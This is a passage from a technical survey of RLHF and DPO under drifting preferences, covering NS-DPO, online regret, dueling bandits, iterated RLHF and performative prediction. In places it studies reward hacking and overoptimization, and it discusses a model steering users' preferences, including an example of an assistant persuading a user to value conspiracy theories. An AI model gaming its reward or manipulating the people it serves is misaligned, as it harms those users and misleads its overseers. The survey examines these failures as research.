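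With a constant reward, i rounds of resetting have the same optimum as a single round with the first reference policy and a penalty of β/i, but the two can differ in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a schedule that lowers the penalty in this way and found that it beat a fixed β but did not match resetting. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the policy close to the region where the reward model proved good in the previous round. The formula for π_K is therefore only a guide to real training, which rarely reaches the exact optimum.

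*TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy preferences distort the policy in one round, using that policy as the next round's reference carries the distortion forward and may amplify it. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports a related effect from repeatedly applying DPO to a small language model with personas such as "lucky" and "misanthropy". The traits grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial one. Restarting changed both the initial weights and the reference policy, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

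An intermediate choice is to make the reference for each round proportional to π_0^(1−λ) × π_(k−1)^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. A short calculation, which is in none of these papers, shows that a reward from j rounds ago then counts λ^j times as much as the latest one. At λ = 0.5, the policy in round 4 would choose A 46% of the time. NS-DPO applies the same kind of discount to individual labels.

### NS-DPO: discounting old labels

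Most follow-ups to DPO change its objective function, according to *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026), which cites NS-DPO as the method that addresses drift over time. In NS-DPO, Son and colleagues first make the reward depend on time. A label given at time t follows a dynamic Bradley-Terry model with reward r(x, y, t), and the objective uses r(x, y, T), the reward at the present time T. The prompts and the reference policy do not change over time, so the derivation for time T proceeds as before.

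The two roles now have different rewards for every old label. NS-DPO does not remove this mismatch. It still computes each label's likelihood as if the present reward had produced it, but gives less weight to the labels for which this is least likely to be true:

loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × [−log σ(β × m)]

where the sum runs over all labels and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The most recent labels, from time T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a label's weight halves about every 13.5 time steps, and after 99 steps it is 0.6%. As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

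*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses time-dependent weights on a much shorter timescale, within a single conversation. It also varies β from turn to turn, because the reference model's reliability changes with the context. The normalizer still cancels because both responses in a comparison belong to the same turn.

### What the NS-DPO bound assumes

Son and colleagues prove their bound for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalization. The features and weights have bounded length, and the weights sum to zero, which removes the arbitrary constant. Three further assumptions concern the data and how much the preferences change:

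- Variation budget: the distances between the weights at successive time steps add up to at most a known number B.
- Feature coverage: the reference policy's responses vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Temporal coverage: every time step has at least a minimum number of labels and at most a maximum, so the number of labels n grows in proportion to T.

The variation budget limits the amount of change but not its timing. Moving from weights of (1, −1) to (−1, 1) uses about 2.8 of the budget, whether the weights jump or drift slowly in a straight line. Going there and back uses twice as much, even though the person ends up with the original preferences. Temporal coverage matters because the method has no model of how preferences change, so a long gap in the labels could hide a change.

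As in the extended bound for reward models, one part of the estimation error comes from having finitely many labels and another from labels that reflect old preferences. Son and colleagues balance the two by setting γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). They then bound the expected reward that the trained policy loses, compared with the best policy for time T, by a quantity of order

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Standard methods have an error of order n^(−1/2) when the reward is constant. At the slower rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many labels instead of four. Son and colleagues note that an earlier version of DPO for labels with a known rate of random errors also has an error of order n^(−1/4). The faster rate is not available to ordinary DPO when preferences change, because its error may then not shrink at all.

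The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n. If a preference drifts at a steady speed, its budget B is proportional to T, and therefore to n, so the bound grows as data accumulate. The theorem is useful for preferences that change by a limited total amount.

The theorem also needs a condition that the paper does not state. Suppose a person prefers A throughout the record and switches to B just after it ends. The budget is the same however long the record is, and all the assumptions can hold. No method can learn about the switch from labels that predate it, so the error cannot shrink towards zero as the theorem implies. The proof wrongly spreads the effect of each change over all T time steps, which understates the effect of changes near the end. The rest of the argument appears to give the n^(−1/4) rate if preferences have been stable for several multiples of 1/(1 − γ) steps before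 the present, because labels from before the last change then have almost no weight.

### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on simulated choices among 16 options, with 20 labels at each of 100 time steps. The eight reward weights stayed constant for the first third of the steps, changed gradually in the middle third, and stayed constant again in the last. The formula above gives γ ≈ 0.94 here. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of the test pairs correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did clearly worse. A method that used only the last 33 steps eventually reached about the same accuracy as NS-DPO but took longer to train. It was less accurate with longer windows, which included labels from before the change had finished.

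They then trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets to which they had added drift over 100 time steps.

| Dataset | Source of the early labels | Source of the late labels | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Answers from the United States | Answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual |
| UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts | One reward model (PairRM) | Another reward model (ArmoRM) | Sudden, at step 51, 66 or 81 |
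| Helpful-Harmless, a set of conversations that test safety | A score for helpfulness | A score for safety | Sudden or gradual |

The test measured how often a model's implicit reward ranked new pairs of responses according to the final preferences. On the survey questions, NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for DPO, and the gap reached nearly 10 points. On the conversations where preferences changed gradually, the gap was over 10 points. The largest gaps, of up to 20 points, followed sudden changes that came late and reversed most of the labels. When the preferences stayed constant, or the change reversed no more than 70% of the labels, the two methods performed about equally well.

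Adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO made little difference, even though it gives the network the missing date. This may be because the test used step 101, which never appeared in training, so the network had to learn on its own that the latest labels were the most relevant.

These experiments show that discounting works when old labels are out of date and the discount suits the change. For the Helpful-Harmless conversations, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which gives γ ≈ 0.76 for a change at step 81 and γ ≈ 0.91 for one at step 51. A developer with real data would usually have to estimate that date, or choose γ by testing values on recent labels.

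Simulated drift cannot show whether real annotators' preferences change, how fast, or in what pattern. The survey experiment replaced Americans with Germans, so no individual changed their mind. The kinds of prompts also stayed the same over time, whereas real users' questions change. In every case, the new preferences lasted until the test. If preferences vary with the seasons, last winter's labels may be more useful this winter than last summer's, but NS-DPO would give last winter's labels less weight because they are older. Finally, a model that ranks given pairs correctly does not necessarily write better responses.

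NS-DPO also does not cover rewards that the policy influences. Its sequence of rewards is the same whatever policy the developer trains, and the developer trains once on a finished dataset. If an assistant has already changed what its users want, NS-DPO gives the most weight to the labels that reflect that influence most strongly, because they are the most recent.

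## Online and iterative RLHF: regret against a fixed preference oracle

NS-DPO trains once on a finished dataset. In online RLHF, people keep labelling while the model trains, so the learner regularly gets fresh evidence of what they want. The standard theory of online RLHF assumes that the rule behind the labels never changes, even though this fresh evidence seems like a natural way to handle a changing reward.

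### The protocol

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe training in T rounds of m comparisons each:

1. The learner fits a reward to all the labels so far and computes the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty.
2. The learner draws m prompts from a fixed distribution and generates two responses to each.
3. The preference oracle labels every pair, and the learner adds the labels to its dataset.

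The preference oracle is whatever answers the comparisons. It may answer the same question differently on two occasions, but the probability of each answer never changes. Here it follows the Bradley-Terry model with a single reward r*(x, y) that does not depend on time.

Developers work similarly. Xiong and colleagues report that the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 typically repeated RLHF about once a week, with crowdworkers judging the newest models. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million existing comparisons, collected about 1.4 million more, and kept the old ones in the training data throughout.

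In this terminology, training is online if it collects new labels. A developer who generates new responses but scores them with an old reward model is still working offline.

In this protocol, the response distribution changes with the policy, so the responses depend on earlier labels. Martingale bounds can handle this dependence. The prompt distribution and the preference oracle still remain fixed.

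### Why old labels keep their value

Let z be the difference between the features of two responses, and let Σ be the sum of the matrices zzᵀ over all past comparisons, plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. For a new pair with difference z, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

error in the predicted reward difference ≤ √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) × √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*))

The square root containing z measures the pair's novelty, or how poorly past comparisons cover it. If there is one feature, λ = 1, and every comparison has z = 1, novelty falls from 1 before any comparisons to 0.1 after 99. The other square root is the total estimation error across all past comparisons. If the reward function stays fixed, this total is at most of order √d/γ, up to logarithmic factors, so the prediction error shrinks as novelty falls.

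Xiong and colleagues cite a lemma that limits how many comparisons can have a novelty above any given level, however long training lasts. With ten features and λ = 1, at most 228 comparisons can have a novelty above 0.5.

Novelty depends only on the questions, so it shrinks whether or not the reward changes. But if the person's present weights stay a fixed distance from the estimate, the estimation error grows as √n, where n is the number of comparisons. This growth cancels the fall in novelty, so the prediction error stops shrinking.

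Collecting more data helps only if the new comparisons are informative. A learner that always acts on its best reward estimate may never retry a kind of response that lost a few early comparisons by chance. An optimistic learner instead considers all the reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well and acts on the one that predicts the highest achievable reward. If that prediction is right, the policy is good, and otherwise the next labels help correct it. Pessimism suits a fixed dataset, where the learner can't test its predictions. Exploration can fade when the oracle is constant, because an option that has clearly lost needs no further trials, but when preferences change, the learner has to keep retesting options it has rejected.

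In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) build optimism into the reward fit by minimising

−log-likelihood of the labels − α × J*(r)

where J*(r) is the highest KL-regularized value that any policy can achieve under reward r, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Adding 1 to every reward would increase the bonus without changing the fit, so they require the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy. In two small simulations, a suitable bonus lowered total regret in the long run but raised it slightly during the first 100 rounds.

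Xiong and colleagues use two policies to explore. The main policy follows the best current estimate, and an "enhancer" policy produces responses that differ from the main policy's in the most uncertain ways, within a KL limit.

### Guarantees for a constant reward

Xiong and colleagues assume a linear reward with d features, a Bradley-Terry oracle and an optimizer that finds the exact best policy for any estimated reward. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons are enough for at least one round to produce a policy within ε of the best. With ten features, reward differences of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons each, up to a constant factor. The learner needs no initial dataset that covers good responses, because the enhancer finds them. The developer still has to identify the good policy, and the algorithm uses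 a validation set to do this.

Mei and colleagues also assume a linear reward, with weights of length at most C. They bound the total regret over T rounds by a quantity of order

exp(2C + C/β) × √(κdT)

where κ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy's probability of a response and the reference policy's. The average regret per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T. However, the exponential factor is about 20 when C = 1 and β = 1, and about 163,000 when β = 0.1. In the second case, the bound on average regret does not fall below 1 until after more than 20 billion rounds. One likely reason is that a weak penalty lets the policy settle on one kind of response, and pairs of similar responses reveal little.

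*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) extends provably efficient exploration beyond linear rewards, and leaves oracles without an underlying reward to future work.

The KL penalty also makes a faster rate possible. A policy trained on a slightly wrong reward falls short of the optimal policy π* by β × KL(π, π*), which is roughly proportional to the square of the reward error. Suppose a user prefers detail by 0.8, β = 1, and the reference policy gives both kinds of answer equally often. An error of 0.2 in the reward difference leads to a loss of about 0.004, and an error of 0.1 leads to a loss of about 0.001. If the error shrinks as 1/√t, the loss per round shrinks as 1/t, and the total over T rounds grows only as log T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a logarithmic bound for an optimistic learner.

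A regret bound also helps a developer who wants a single policy to deploy. Chen and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, a regret bound also limits the number of samples needed to learn a good policy. The simplest method is to pick one of the T policies at random, since its expected loss is the total regret divided by T. This method works only if the reward is constant. Otherwise, each policy's regret is measured against what people wanted in that round, and a policy that did well in round 10 may do poorly by round T.

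### A general preference function that never changes

Some theories drop the reward. Their oracle is a function P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability of preferring y to y′ given x. These preferences can form cycles, which leave no best option. In this approach, called Nash learning, the learner therefore looks for a Nash policy, one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, analyse oracles of the form

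P(y ≻ y′ | x) = μ(φᵀΘφ′)

where φ and φ′ are the features of the two responses and μ is a function such as the logistic. The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the responses reverses the sign. For a policy's loss, Lee and colleagues use ½ minus its win rate against its strongest opponent, adjusted for the penalty. A learner that simply follows its current estimate has a total loss that grows at most as (log T)² or as √T, whichever bound is smaller. The faster rate holds for a broad class of penalties besides KL. The learner can do without optimism because the theorem assumes that the available responses cover every direction of the feature space.

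Θ is the same in every round, so the theory replaces one constant reward with one constant matrix. In the earlier example of a person whose favourite changed over three periods, a skew-symmetric matrix with entries of ±0.108 exactly reproduces the cycle in the pooled labels. The Nash policy for the pooled data chooses each option a third of the time, and without a penalty its loss is zero. This more general model still misses what the person wanted in each period, because their favourite at the time beats the mixture 70% of the time.

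### Static and dynamic regret

Dueling bandits are a simpler version of online RLHF, with K options and no prompts. In each round the learner picks two options, which may be the same, and sees which one wins. Its regret for the round is the probability that a benchmark option would beat each pick, averaged over the two picks, minus ½. According to *ANACONDA* (2022), the classical theory assumes that the matrix of win probabilities is the same in every round.

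Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, let the preference matrix change over time, so the choice of benchmark matters. Static regret compares the learner with the single option that does best over the whole period, while dynamic regret compares it with a sequence of options, such as the best one in each round. The two are equal when the oracle is constant and there is a clear best option.

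Suppose a person prefers A to B 80% of the time for 6,000 rounds, then prefers B to A 80% of the time for 4,000 rounds. Picking the worse option twice in a round adds 0.3 to the regret.

| Learner | Static regret | Dynamic regret | Loss per round at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 0 | 1,200 | 0.3 |
| Switches to B 500 rounds after the change | −1,050 | 150 | 0 |
| Switches to B at once | −1,200 | 0 | 0 |

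The learner that always picks A has zero static regret, because A is the best single option overall, yet it gives the person the worse option in each of the last 4,000 rounds. If the person keeps preferring B, the learner's static regret stays at zero until round 12,000, when the person has preferred B for as long as A.

Saha and Gupta prove that static regret can be kept to order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for any sequence of preferences, even if the oracle changes. But static regret is measured against the best fixed option, which may be a poor standard, just as the best fixed ratings may be in the analysis of Elo.

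### What it costs to follow a changing oracle

Without a limit on how preferences change, dynamic regret can grow in proportion to T. Saha and Gupta therefore consider two limits, the number of switches S and a variation budget V, which sums the largest change in any win probability from each round to the next.

Their algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit method, each of which picks one option and tries to beat the other's pick. After every round, each option also receives a small share of the total weight, so an option that has been losing for a long time can recover quickly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret is of order √(SKT) if the learner knows S, and S√(KT) if it doesn't. With 100 switches, not knowing S makes the bound ten times larger. Under a known variation budget, the main term is

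V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

and Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can improve on the √(SKT) and T^(2/3) rates in the worst case.

A short calculation by Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, shows where the exponent 2/3 comes from. Their learner sees numerical rewards instead of comparisons, but the trade-off is the same. Suppose the learner discards all its data every b rounds. Learning from scratch costs about √b per block, or T/√b in total, and using data up to b rounds old costs about b × V. The sum is

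T/√b + b × V

With b = (T/V)^(2/3), both terms equal V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Over a million rounds with a total change of 1, the learner should restart every 10,000 rounds and loses about 0.02 per round, ignoring constants. With a total change of 1,000, it should restart every 100 rounds and loses about 0.2 per round.

If preferences drift at a steady speed v, then V = vT and the bound becomes v^(1/3) × T. The bound on average regret per round therefore does not shrink as T grows, and the matching lower bound means that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for every drift of that speed. Some kinds of drift can be much easier. If a person wants A on weekdays and B at weekends, their preferences use up the budget at a steady rate, but a learner that knows the day of the week can serve them well.

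Algorithms can also differ less in practice than the theorems imply. In Saha and Gupta's simulations, an older algorithm with only a static guarantee had nearly the same dynamic regret as their own.

Discarding everything the learner knows on a schedule is also wasteful. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, keep some of that knowledge and restart when the learner's rewards suggest that restarting would help. In two simulated environments, their changes reduced dynamic regret by 74% and 91% compared with scheduled full restarts. This would be harder to do in RLHF, because the developer sees only labels and not the person's actual reward.

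### Iterated RLHF with a gold reward that cannot move

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied overoptimization in language models over repeated rounds of RLHF. Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score from the learned reward model keeps rising while its true reward stalls or falls. To measure the true reward, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled all the data and judged the results. The learned reward models were about a hundred times smaller, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments.

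In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the responses, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds and compared several ways of carrying data, reward models and policies from one round to the next.

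Repeated rounds helped with every way of combining the data. After one round, policies that moved far from the starting model (a KL divergence above about 200) fell to negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies at the same distance kept positive scores. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training each reward model on the concatenated data from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the newest data did worse, and a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds was only slightly better than that. Concatenation therefore seems to help mainly by providing more labels, but the work of training each reward model grows with the number of rounds.

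Restarting from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable choice of starting policy. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy did not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The gold model never changes, so a label from round 1 is still as accurate in round 4, and keeping it adds information without adding bias. The gold model's labels also don't shift in response to the policies being compared, whereas people's might. Under these conditions, deleting old labels can help only by saving computation or by focusing the reward model on the newest kinds of response.

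If the oracle changes, the newest labels alone could beat the pooled ones, as they do in the 80-to-20 example. With 100 comparisons per round on a preference near 50%, a simple calculation shows that pooling four rounds gives a smaller mean squared error only if the win rate has moved by less than about 6 percentage points since the first three rounds. Restarting from the supervised model might still be good advice, because it removes whatever the policy learned from outdated rewards.

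Wolf and colleagues kept the gold reward fixed between rounds, although their set-up would make it easy to vary. With real annotators, a developer could check how well the last round's reward model predicts the new labels. A fall in accuracy could mean that the labelling rule has changed, or only that the new policy writes new kinds of responses. Asking people to relabel a random sample of old pairs avoids this problem, because the responses are the same and only the labelling rule can have changed.

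## Performative prediction: when a deployed model changes its own data

The standard theory of online RLHF lets the policy affect which responses people compare, but not how they judge them. Performative prediction drops this restriction. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, when a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers take that road and may cause a traffic jam. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of what happens when developers deploy models that make such predictions and retrain them on the resulting data.

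### The distribution map

In this theory, θ stands for the parameters of the deployed model. For a reward model, these are the estimated reward parameters. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that people produce after a developer deploys model θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

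Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data, so a model can be good in two senses. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the deployed model produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data produced by its own deployment. The two senses coincide if the data distribution D(θ) is the same for every θ, as ordinary learning theory assumes.

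Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can test a model for stability on that model's own data, but to confirm optimality they would need to know what data every other model would produce.

In the basic theory of performative prediction, the data change only when the deployed model does. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map from models to data distributions "remains fixed", so deploying the same model on two different dates must produce the same distribution. This rules out drift that would happen anyway, such as a taste that shifts with age. The theory therefore lets the data change but still assumes that the rule linking models to data is constant. Bob's case violates even this assumption, because his assistant persuaded him to value conspiracy theories,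 and bringing back the original assistant would not restore his original tastes.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two concepts with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a signal X, which is 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, but the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the influence of the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, three models stand out:

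| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | True chance of heads when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The ordinary optimum, θ = μ, is the best model for a coin whose bias doesn't depend on the forecast. Once the model is deployed, its forecast raises the chance of heads to 74%, so the forecast is slightly too low.

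Retraining on data from model θ gives a new model with parameter μ + εθ. A model is stable when retraining leaves θ unchanged. This happens at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the model's forecasts are exactly right.

The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. Its forecasts are too extreme, but it has the lowest loss because extreme forecasts make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The gain in predictability outweighs the error in the forecast. Retraining would undo this gain by moving θ back to 0.27 and then towards 0.25.

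Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways to lower a model's loss. Learning fits the data that the current model produces, and steering moves people towards data that are easier to fit. On data from the stable model, the optimal model has a loss of 0.194, which is worse than the stable model's 0.188. After the optimal model is deployed, steering lowers its loss by 0.011, to 0.183. *Performative Power* (2022) notes that the distinction applies to other objectives too, so a firm could steer people towards whatever earns it the most.

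### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. The constants β and γ here are unrelated to the KL penalty and the discount factor.

- The loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning that as a function of the parameters it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction.
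- The map has a sensitivity ε below γ/β. Changing the model by a distance s moves the data distribution by at most εs, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

To see why, suppose two developers deploy models θ and φ and each retrains on the resulting data. The two datasets differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βε‖θ − φ‖ at any point. In a bowl with curvature of at least γ, a change of slope moves the lowest point by at most that change divided by γ. If G(θ) is the retrained model, then

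‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. If φ is the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, the distance to it is multiplied by at most εβ/γ each round. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so this factor is 0.2. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that no better general rate is possible when retraining on only the latest data.

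Under similar conditions, every stable model is also within 2Lε/γ of every performatively optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If the model influences its data only weakly, a developer who finds a stable model therefore loses little by not finding an optimal one.

The conditions are sufficient, but retraining can converge without them. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change these features a little, and diverged when they could change them a lot. Taking one gradient step per round also converged when applicants could change little, even though applicants in every run could change more than the limit in the theorem for that method.

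### When retraining never settles

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable model. A model forecasts a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 if θ is lower, and the loss is the squared error. After a forecast of 0 the outcome is 1, so retraining gives a forecast of 1. The outcome is then 0, so the next forecast is 0. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and each has the largest possible loss, 1. The performative optimum is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4.

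Users who tire of whatever style they get could cause the same cycle. If they want short answers when the assistant mostly gives detailed ones, and detailed answers when it mostly gives short ones, a developer who always retrains on the latest labels will keep switching between the two.

The map in this example jumps, so it has no finite sensitivity. Retraining can also cycle when influence is weak, if the loss is not strongly convex. Suppose the loss is y × θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces y = εθ for some small positive ε. Whenever y is positive, however small, the best response is θ = −1. Deploying that makes y negative, so the best response becomes θ = 1, which makes y positive again.

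*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists do not expect an efficient algorithm for either problem. Replacing retraining with a cleverer method is therefore unlikely to solve the problem in general. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model, but it concerns the worst case, so particular problems may still be easy.

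### Stable mixtures of models

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both obstacles by letting the developer choose at random among several models. In each round t, the developer deploys a model θ_t and receives a data point from D(θ_t). The paper uses static regret, which is the developer's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data points. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero, whatever data arrive.

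The theorem concerns the mixture that picks one of the T deployed models with equal probability. In expectation,

loss of the mixture ≤ lowest loss of any single model on the mixture's data + regret/T

The mixture is therefore stable up to an error of regret/T for any distribution map, including discontinuous ones. A no-regret guarantee covers data that an adversary chooses after seeing each model, so it also covers people who react to the model. The remaining gaps between sampled and expected losses cancel on average, by the same martingale argument used for adaptive comparisons. The theorem assumes a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm.

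If the loss is convex, its gradients have length at most 1, and the allowed parameters are at most 2 apart, online gradient descent has an error of at most 3/√T after T rounds, or 0.03 after 10,000 rounds. For strongly convex losses, the error shrinks roughly as 1/T, and retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest, is enough to achieve this rate.

In the alternating example, suppose the first forecast is 1 and the model is then repeatedly retrained on all past data. The next forecasts are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They approach 1/2, and about half the outcomes are 0. No single forecast does better than 1/2 on such data, so the mixture of these forecasts is stable in the limit, although no single model is stable. The mixture is also close to performatively optimal in this example, but this is not true in general.

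Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to data that depend on every model deployed so far and on outside drift. This removes the assumption of a fixed map but gives a weaker guarantee, which is only that no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually arrived. In the dueling-bandit example, where the preference for A falls from 80% to 20% after 6,000 of 10,000 rounds, a model that always forecasts the average, 56%, meets this standard even though its forecast is 36 percentage points too high at the end.

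### Why stability is not approval

A stable model fits the data it produces, but those data may be poor evidence of the model's quality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data give no reason to change them.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an extreme case. An event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is stable, and is almost perfectly calibrated because the event happens half the time. But the squared loss is about 1/4, the highest any forecast can produce, while always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 has a loss of only 0.01.

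Performative optimality would be no better as a sign of approval. The forecasts of 0 and 1 have a low loss because they make the event almost impossible or almost certain. In an invented example, an assistant's users come to prefer whatever they are given, so the share who prefer detail always equals the model's forecast p. Every forecast is stable, and the squared loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50%, 0.09 at 90% and zero at 100%. The assistant scores best when it has made all its users want the same thing. The loss measures how predictable people are, and whether becoming more predictable leaves them better off is a separate, normative question.

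A firm's power to steer people depends on its position in the market. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most power, and personalised predictions increase it. Two competing firms with interchangeable services have none in this model. Users who have spent years with one assistant may not regard another as interchangeable.

### What this means for reward models

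For a reward model, a data point consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. Deploying the model means training a policy on it and releasing that policy. D(θ) is the distribution of the comparisons the developer then collects. The policy can change D(θ) by changing what people compare, which violates the assumption of a fixed sampling distribution, or by changing how they judge it, which violates the assumption of an uninfluenced reward. In the iterated RLHF experiment by Wolf and colleagues, only the responses changed between rounds, because a fixed gold model supplied every label.

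If the policy changes only which outputs people compare, the change is often harmless in principle. When the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a constant reward that the network can represent, that reward has the lowest expected loss on any set of comparisons, so it is stable whatever the policy does. Retraining can still go wrong if data are limited or the network can only approximate the reward. If the policy also changes people's judgements, the best-fitting reward depends on which policy they have been using.

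Performative optimality is a poor goal for a reward model even if nobody's preferences change. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts perfectly still has an average loss of 0.62 on pairs where people choose one response 69% of the time, but only 0.20 on pairs where they choose one 95% of the time. A reward model could therefore lower its performative risk by leading the policy to generate pairs with one obviously bad response.

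A neural reward model violates several premises of the theorems. A linear reward on fixed features does better.

| Premise | Linear reward | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex loss | only with an added penalty on large weights | fails in general |
| Low sensitivity | depends on people and on the KL penalty | depends on people and on the KL penalty |
| Map without memory | fails if influence lasts | fails if influence lasts |
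| Efficient no-regret algorithm | known | none known in general |

The Bradley-Terry loss is not strongly convex even for a linear reward, because one comparison gives no information about features that have the same value in both responses. Perdomo and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to solve the same problem in their loan simulation. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to guarantee convergence may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

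Sensitivity depends partly on the KL penalty, because policy optimization amplifies small changes in reward more when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the reference policy gives detailed and short answers equally often, and retraining moves the estimated reward difference from −0.05 to +0.05. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy goes from 38% detailed answers to 62%. With a coefficient of 0.01, it goes from 0.7% to 99.3%, nearly as abrupt as the jump in the alternating example.

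Khorsandi and colleagues analyse conditions on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks better, since the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the predicted reward difference even when it is not convex in the network's weights. But the logistic curve flattens at large reward differences, so unless rewards stay close together, the theorem applies only when the model has very little influence on its data. The same flattening weakens the bound for reward models. The theorem also requires that the network can represent any mixture of two reward functions it can represent individually, which a fixed network size does not guarantee. For non-convex losses, Anagnostides and colleagues describe a weaker, local form of stability, which requires only that no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss to first order.

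The no-regret theorem covers the linear reward model, since its loss is the logistic loss on feature differences. With d features and T deployments, online Newton step gives an error of order d × (log T)/T. A developer who repeats RLHF four times, as Wolf and colleagues did, has far too few deployments for this bound to mean much. The developer would also have to keep serving policies trained on early reward models, because the theorem guarantees the stability of only the mixture, not of the latest model on its own.

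## When the policy changes the reward: performative reinforcement learning and iterative RLHF

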